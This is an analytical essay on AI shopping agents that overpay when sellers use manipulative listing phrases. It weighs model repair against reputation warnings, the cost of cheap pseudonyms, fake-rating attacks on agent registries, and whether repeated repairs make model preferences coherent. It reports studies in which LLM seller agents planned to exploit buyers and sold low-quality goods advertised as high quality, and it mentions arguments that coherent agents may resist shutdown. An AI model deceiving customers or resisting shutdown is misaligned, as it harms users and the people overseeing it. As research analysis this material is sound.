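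Small and open developers would find liability hardest to bear. A large company can spread refunds over millions of subscribers, but one popular exploit could bankrupt a small company. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair downloaded copies or collect fees from most of their users, so making it pay for every later loss might stop it from publishing models. A sensible compromise, based on the European directive's emphasis on control, would make a developer liable for an exploit on its own servers until it repaired the model, but for downloaded copies only until it had published a repair and warned operators. After that, victims who used old copies would have to seek compensation from the businesses that ran them.

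Full liability could also lead developers to make their agents' filters too strict, because they would pay for every successful exploit but not for the honest purchases the filters block. Competition for customers would limit this, since users notice refusals more easily than poor prices.

It also matters when a developer's liability begins. The developer could owe refunds only for losses after it receives a usable report. In the fleet example with 10,000 exploited episodes a day and a 14-day fix, those refunds would cover $420,000 of the $423,000 that users lose, which would give the developer a strong reason to finish the repair. But it would also have a reason not to look for incidents, because it would owe nothing until it knew about them. Liability could instead begin when the first user or outside researcher reports the exploit. That would weaken the reason not to look, although liability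 might never begin for bad bargains that nobody reports.

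## When does repairing the model work better than warning agents about exploiters?

Refunds compensate users after a loss. Until a repair is ready, agents could avoid some losses by warning one another about exploiters through a reputation system.

Suppose a seller discovers that agents pay $3 too much whenever a listing contains the phrase "a fair price for a careful buyer". Once someone records the seller's name in a shared system, every agent that checks the system can immediately avoid that seller, whichever company developed the agent. But the warning stops working if the seller returns under a new name, and it doesn't protect agents from a second seller who has copied the phrase. Repairing the model so that it no longer overpays when it sees the phrase would protect it from both sellers, whatever names they use. However, the repair might take two weeks, and it would protect only one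 developer's models.

Both methods work only if someone notices the overpayment. A developer can compare prices across many deals, but an agent that received the right item will probably give the seller a good rating even if it overpaid.

### The cost of distrusting newcomers

Long before AI agents, economists studied what happens to reputation when people can easily change their names online. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group whose members are paired at random each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can look up what a name has done in earlier rounds.

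If players can't change their names, the others can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a player can cheat and then return under a new name, looking like a newcomer. The group could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but in a large group somebody would soon make a mistake or cause trouble for fun, and cooperation would collapse.

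A more robust arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. Starting again then costs more than a player can gain by cheating. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff is about

1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 under full cooperation. With 10% of players leaving each round, the dues cost the group about 5% of what it could have earned. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the group is large and mistakes are rare but unavoidable. Distrust of newcomers is therefore the price of a reputation system with free names, and honest newcomers have to pay it too. On eBay, for example, new sellers may have to accept lower prices.

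The dues needed to deter a dishonest seller can be large if exploitation is hard to notice. In the earlier fleet example, it took about 1,000 victims to produce one usable report. At $3 per victim, the seller would make about $3,000 under a new name before the first warning. Dues would have to be at least that high to deter the seller, and many honest small shops could not afford them. If a warning came after ten victims, dues of $30 would be enough.

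Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, but it has a similar problem, because a fee that deters rich cheats also keeps out poor but honest players. They prefer a system in which an intermediary gives each person only one name per marketplace. With suitable encryption, the intermediary can do this without learning which name belongs to whom. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each AI agent to a human so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. Either system would make it much harder for the seller to return, but someone would have to reliably check identities across every marketplace the agents use.

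Even an agent with a good reputation can be risky to trust. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that sells a service and can cheat its customers, then start again. In one numerical example, an honest seller keeps 10% of the money that passes through it, while a dishonest one can take 99%. Ignoring other costs, cheating on $1,000 of business brings in an extra $890 immediately. If a better reputation raises the business to $10,000, the extra is $8,900. The seller also has more future income to lose, but if it can rebuild its reputation quickly, that loss may not be enough to keep it honest.

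### Would AI sellers exploit the early period?

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. They ran the simulation five times, for ten rounds each. Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality products and could advertise either kind as high quality. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, then gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which became public after a delay. A high-quality product earned its seller $4, and a low-quality one sold as high quality earned $6.

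In the study's headline result for the early period, sellers stated an intention to exploit it in an average of 43.4% of their interview answers per run, with a standard deviation of 14.0 percentage points across the five runs. The researchers interviewed every seller in every round, which gave 100 answers per run. They asked each one to imagine the start of the market, when buyers could not see a seller's history. The seller could "Exploit" by selling low quality while buyers were "blind", or "Build" by selling high quality to make a good first impression.

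The 43.4% figure is therefore not the share of sellers who cheated or the share of early sales that were fraudulent. Nine-tenths of the answers came after the first round, and the question suggested the strategy. In their written reasoning, the sellers said little about deception in the early rounds and sharply more in rounds 8 to 10, as the market neared its end.

There is better evidence that the sellers were willing to cheat at all. In the same part of the study, 26.2% of the products they listed were low-quality ones advertised as high quality. They also cleared their reputation and started again 10.6 times per run. How much they cheated is uncertain, because in another part of the study, also with ratings alone, only about 13% of sales were false.

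The experiment provides little evidence on whether reputation deters cheating. Buyers bought every product on offer, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. According to Lei and colleagues' analysis, a seller interested only in profit would have cheated every time.

Another experiment let sellers back a claim of high quality with $8 in escrow (money that a third party holds). A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the $8 if it was false. False sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Escrow has an advantage over ratings because a seller can't escape the penalty by changing its name. But it only works for claims that someone can check, and "a fair price for a careful buyer" is too vague to disprove.

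### False praise and false warnings

Agents already have a shared reputation system of this kind, but it works badly. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where AI agents can register and anyone except an agent's own operators can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its use on three blockchains up to May 2026, when the registries held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings.

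The median cost of submitting a rating was between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain, and reviewers didn't have to prove they had ever dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or task. The researchers flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as probable fakes because their accounts had received their first money from a common source. A common source of money doesn't prove fraud, but the largest groups of flagged reviewers also moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels. Without the flagged reviewers, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base would have had no ratings left.

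False warnings are just as cheap. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The seller with the profitable phrase could therefore drive buyers away from honest competitors for a few cents. But the standard warns against averaging every rating, and if the median were used instead, an attacker would have to corrupt about half of the ratings.

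Better designs can make this kind of manipulation much more expensive. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by the chains of past payments that connect it to businesses the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes using networks of trust to limit how much a buyer's agent can put at risk, since a good score alone doesn't limit this. Both ideas make fake identities less useful, but a new, honest seller also has few connections, so it would probably still have to accept worse treatment until it became established.

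### Conflicts of interest in central repair

Central repair avoids fake reviewers, but it lets one company decide what counts as exploitation. Some users want their agents to pay extra for a familiar brand or a seller with a good story. If the developer trains its agents to ignore a phrase, the phrase also stops working for sellers who use it honestly, and they may never find out why their sales have fallen. A reputation system at least lets buyers reach different judgements about the same seller.

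The developer may also serve both sides of the trade, as Anthropic did in *Project Deal*. If the seller's own agent came up with the phrase, one of the developer's customers is pleased with the result and another has lost $3. A developer that earned a commission on each sale, or charged sellers more than buyers, would have a financial reason to call the phrase good salesmanship. But the developer could also prevent the problem by training its selling agents not to use the phrase.

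Developers may also hide their findings from rivals, since an agent that resists a trick is easier to sell if competing agents still fall for it. If the developer that found the trick runs 30% of shopping agents, keeping it secret leaves the other 70% exposed.

AI companies have a channel for sharing such findings. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks and "adversarial inputs" as examples, and a phrase that makes agents overpay might qualify as the latter. But sharing is voluntary, and the forum's *Progress Update* emphasises risks to public safety and security, such as chemical weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A developer could therefore comply with the agreement without reporting a $3 overcharge.

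### Using warnings while the repair is on its way

The two methods work well together, because warnings can reduce losses while the developer works on a repair. The earlier loss formula added the losses before the first usable report (s/q) to those during the fix (E × s × F). If warnings prevent a share b of the losses during the fix, the expected loss becomes

s/q + (1 − b) × E × s × F.

Warnings can't reduce the first term, the losses before detection, because nobody can warn about an exploit before someone notices it. The second term, the losses between detection and the fix, was $420,000 with 10,000 exploited episodes a day and a 14-day fix, so warnings that prevent half of those losses would save $210,000.

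The share b depends mainly on how quickly sellers can return. For a rough calculation, suppose that a seller exploits 1,000 agents on average under each new name before a warning reaches every agent at once and stops it, and that the seller then needs some time to rebuild its sales under another name. The share b is then the fraction of time a seller spends rebuilding. The table divides the same 10,000 daily episodes equally among the sellers.

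| Sellers using the phrase | Time each needs to return | Share of losses that warnings prevent (b) | Approximate loss during the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0% | $420,000 |
| 1 | 1 hour | 29% | $296,000 |
| 1 | 1 day | 91% | $38,000 |
| 10 | 1 day | 50% | $210,000 |
| 100 | 1 day | 9% | $382,000 |

If buyers distrust newcomers, sellers take longer to return and warnings prevent more of the losses. But warnings become less effective as more sellers copy the phrase, while a single repair covers all of them. Agents have to discover each seller separately, and each seller has fewer victims per day who could expose it.

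Each method can also supply information for the other. A developer that sees warnings from other companies' agents can search its own records for deals with the same sellers and find the phrase sooner. Once repaired, its agents can recognise the phrase and report every seller who tries it, which helps agents that haven't been repaired yet.

Warnings work better than repair when the exploiters are few and easy to identify, and when they can't easily change their names, as with licensed businesses or well-known brands. They also work better when the victims use models from many developers, or downloaded open-weight copies that the developer can't update. Warnings also suit dishonesty that doesn't depend on a weakness in the model. If a seller takes payment and ships an empty box, retraining the buyer's agent will do little, but a warning can keep the next buyer away.

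Repairing the model works better than warning agents when exploiters can easily change names, when many sellers use the same trick, or when nobody can tell who is behind it, as when the manipulative phrase appears in an anonymous review. It also works better when most victims use one developer's hosted agents and a single change can stop a whole family of exploits. For small overcharges, repair may be the only one of the two that works, because the victims' agents will keep recommending the seller.

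## Does repairing exploited weaknesses make a model's preferences coherent?

A developer that keeps repairing its agents removes one exploitable weakness after another. It might therefore end up with a model whose preferences are coherent, even if it never aimed for that. The argument runs as follows:

1. Exploiters can take money from any agent whose preferences are incoherent.
2. The developer notices when they do.
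3. The developer then trains the model until its preferences no longer allow the exploit.
4. After enough repairs no incoherence remains, so the model maximises expected utility.

This is an older argument about advanced AI in general, applied to deployed agents. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every possible outcome a score, weights each score by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit this description exactly when they satisfy four axioms, two of which are transitivity and independence. The third, completeness, requires that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The fourth, continuity, requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it ranks some gamble between A and C above B and another below B.

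Some AI safety researchers expect agents with coherent preferences to gather resources and resist shutdown, so the argument matters for safety as well as for fraud.

### A repair that leaves the cycle in place

The agent in the money pump prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays $1 for each swap. Suppose the developer trains it never to pay for an item it has already given up in the same conversation. An exploiter can still get it to trade A for C and then C for B, but the agent now refuses to buy back A. The pump stops after $2, however long the conversation lasts. The agent's preferences across separate conversations are as cyclic as before.

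This repair isn't very good, because the agent has paid $2 to end up with B when it could have kept A, which it prefers. A stricter rule would stop it from accepting anything it likes less than an item it has given up. The agent would then pay $1 for C and refuse B, because it likes B less than A. It would finish with C, which it prefers to A, but its preferences would still be cyclic.

A defender of the argument could answer that both rules work only within an episode. Suppose three users' agents hold B, C and A, and the exploiter holds another A. The exploiter swaps its A for the first agent's B, that B for the second agent's C, and that C for the third agent's A, collecting $1 each time. It ends with an A and $3 more than it started with, while the three users together own the same items as before and have $3 less. No agent has traded twice, so neither rule applies. If the users all value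 the items alike, they have gained nothing as a group from the trades. To stop this, the developer would have to give the agents a shared record of trades or remove the cycle itself.

That is a good reason to retrain the model, but the developer can't tell from the incident which of the three preferences is wrong. If users prefer C to A and the developer reverses that preference, the model's preferences may become transitive, and it may consistently buy A when users want C.

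### Do incoherent preferences always lead to losses?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem establishes the link between incoherence and loss. People often cite theorems to show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects its axioms to expected utility, not to losses. Other commonly cited theorems constrain only the agent's beliefs, or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive.

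Thornley mainly disputes completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. A trader could exploit the gap by getting the person to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone.

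The owner can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they turned down earlier. Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. So a developer could stop the exploit with a rule much like the ones above without closing the gap.

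A critic replied with a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences can't be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof, but noted that ruling out cycles is much weaker than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The critic largely agreed about the mathematics, and thought earlier writers had merely left the completeness assumption unstated.

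Adam Bales, another philosopher, suspects that the argument for completeness does work if the aim is to model how an AI system behaves. He instead finds a flaw in the argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a risk of some outcome, whether that risk is one in ten or one in a billion. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a small reduction in risk for its penny, so it has not suffered a guaranteed loss.

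### Which inconsistencies get repaired?

Incoherence that could cost an agent money does so only if somebody exploits it. Bales points out that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefit. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are transitive. On a three-member board, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Boards in competitive markets still vote, presumably because exploitation is rare or voting is worth the risk.

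The developer's loop is selective in the same way. The developer repairs an inconsistency only if an exploiter finds and profits from it, someone reports the losses, and the developer decides the repair is worth the cost. Suppose a repair costs $50,000 and the developer bears all the losses. If the exploit takes $3 per episode in 10,000 episodes a day, the repair pays for itself in less than two days. At ten episodes a day, that takes about four and a half years, and if nobody exploits the inconsistency, the repair never pays for itself. A model could go through years of repairs and still have many inconsistencies in choices that no counterparty can profit from.

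AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists similar conditions for an agent that reforms itself. The agent must be able to detect its incoherence, stand to lose enough from it to care, want to become coherent and have the power to change its preferences. AI Impacts adds that something similar might hold for an agent's creators, but that it is less clear they would want coherence itself, beyond wanting the agent to share their preferences. This seems right for shopping agents. An agent that always buys the most expensive brand may be coherent, but its developer would still want to repair it.

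Many exploits also don't depend on incoherent preferences. A coherent agent can believe a false product listing or a fake licence demand, and Bales notes that fraudsters usually rely on false information. Repairs against hidden instructions or fake pages therefore create no obvious pressure towards coherence, and they take up the time of engineers who could be fixing incoherent preferences. Filters and permission rules can stop a money pump without changing the model's preferences. Retraining does change the model, but perhaps only for cases close to the training examples, as KataGo's remaining weakness to new rings suggests.

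Bales settles on a weaker claim that better fits the loop of exploitation and repair. Pressure to avoid exploitation may push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. A shopping agent would make this shift when haggling over common products long before it did so in other situations.

### Would a coherent model pursue goals of its own?

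Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that even a coherent agent need not be goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. A robot that twitches on the floor maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Similarly, the agent that pays $3 to go round the cycle may value the round trip, like a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and back.

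Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent such a utility function for it, since its actual motives may still conflict. She imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it upgraded for. If the assistant really just wants good gym access and low prices, it has a reason to change. Grace expects an agent that makes such changes to keep roughly the same goals and pursue them with less waste. She thinks coherence makes goal-directed behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is.

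The pressure toward coherence could come from the agent itself, from the process that produces it or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace focuses on agents that reform themselves and says she hasn't thought through the other two routes, though she notes that an assistant's makers would have similar reasons to stop it wasting money. She doesn't discuss repairs after deployment, but fleet-wide learning fits her account as a case where the makers apply the pressure. A developer can compare many episodes and retrain the model, so it can meet two of AI Impacts' conditions that a forgetful copy can't.

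Shah replied that he did not object to this if the agent already cares about something reasonably simple. He was objecting to the idea that intelligence alone gives a system goals. The two then largely agreed that a force of unknown strength may turn weak goals into stronger ones. Another commenter remained unconvinced that anyone knows what expected utility means for a real system, and compared it to health points in a video game, which are useful in the game but would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

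A shopping agent has a goal within an episode because its user supplies one. Repairing exploited weaknesses could make the model better at pursuing whatever goal it receives, but that wouldn't require the model to have any goal that lasts from one episode to the next.

### Are newer models more consistent?

If repair made preferences coherent, later models should be more consistent than earlier ones. Some studies find that stronger models are more consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between pairs of possible states of the world. The probability of a cycle among three options fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% in the largest.

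In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they picked. On Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Part of this trend came from models that favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position, and excluding the six most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.60. On professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

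The trend looks even weaker on a harder test. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses 100 statements about the world, each written in seven versions from least to most desirable. Models chose between each version and 30 other statements. As the versions become more desirable, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them over the same alternative. Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of 59.5% of the comparisons.

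| GPT-5.4 version | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Of the three model sizes, the largest was less consistent than the middle one, and all three improved when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning didn't help every model, though, and GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The models nearly always ranked the seven versions correctly when comparing them directly, so the failures appeared only when other statements were involved.

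Under this test, a single small dip counts as a failure, but a model that ignores the differences between versions and always makes the same choice passes. Such insensitivity does occur. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off between competing objectives, and the intensity of the scenario had a statistically significant effect on choices in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off.

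Results also depend on how researchers present the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000, but when the options were nearly identical, many models favoured one because of its position. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each ranked moral violations in six sets of cases. Changing the order of presentation changed the ranking or made it inconsistent in 26 of the 30 results.

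Random error doesn't explain all of this inconsistency. If a model has one fixed ranking plus random error and picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this condition in every combination of model and dataset it tested.

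The inconsistency most relevant to a shopping agent is in price estimates. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined models' estimates of what a person would pay and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. Suppose a model estimates that its user would pay $50 for one lamp, $40 for another, and $15 to exchange the second for the first. A seller could sell the agent the second lamp for $40 and then charge $15 for the exchange, collecting $55 for a lamp the agent values at $50.

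Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that training can't fully remove cycles from a language model's answers to separate prompts. The model either picks the answer most likely to follow a text or samples one according to its probability, and he argues that neither method can always match a choice based on the value of the options. His proof assumes that the probabilities respect the meaning of the text and that the model stays uncertain about which option is preferable. The model may avoid cycles within one conversation, but an exploiter can move from copy to copy. The near-perfect scores on simple menus suggest that cycles can at least become rare.

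None of these measurements isolates the effect of repair. Models of different generations and sizes also differ in their training data and methods, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which training choices drive the preferences they found. Ajayi and colleagues compared GLM-4.5 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with pass rates of 10.1% and 79.5%, but that training covers far more than repairs. They also scored the earlier version from its raw probabilities, where tiny dips are probably more common than in counts of actual choices.

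*ELSPR* (2025) has a more suitable design because it fine-tuned copies of the same model on preference data with and without the intransitive cases. However, the models judged written answers, and the researchers selected the cases because they were intransitive, whether or not anyone could have exploited them.
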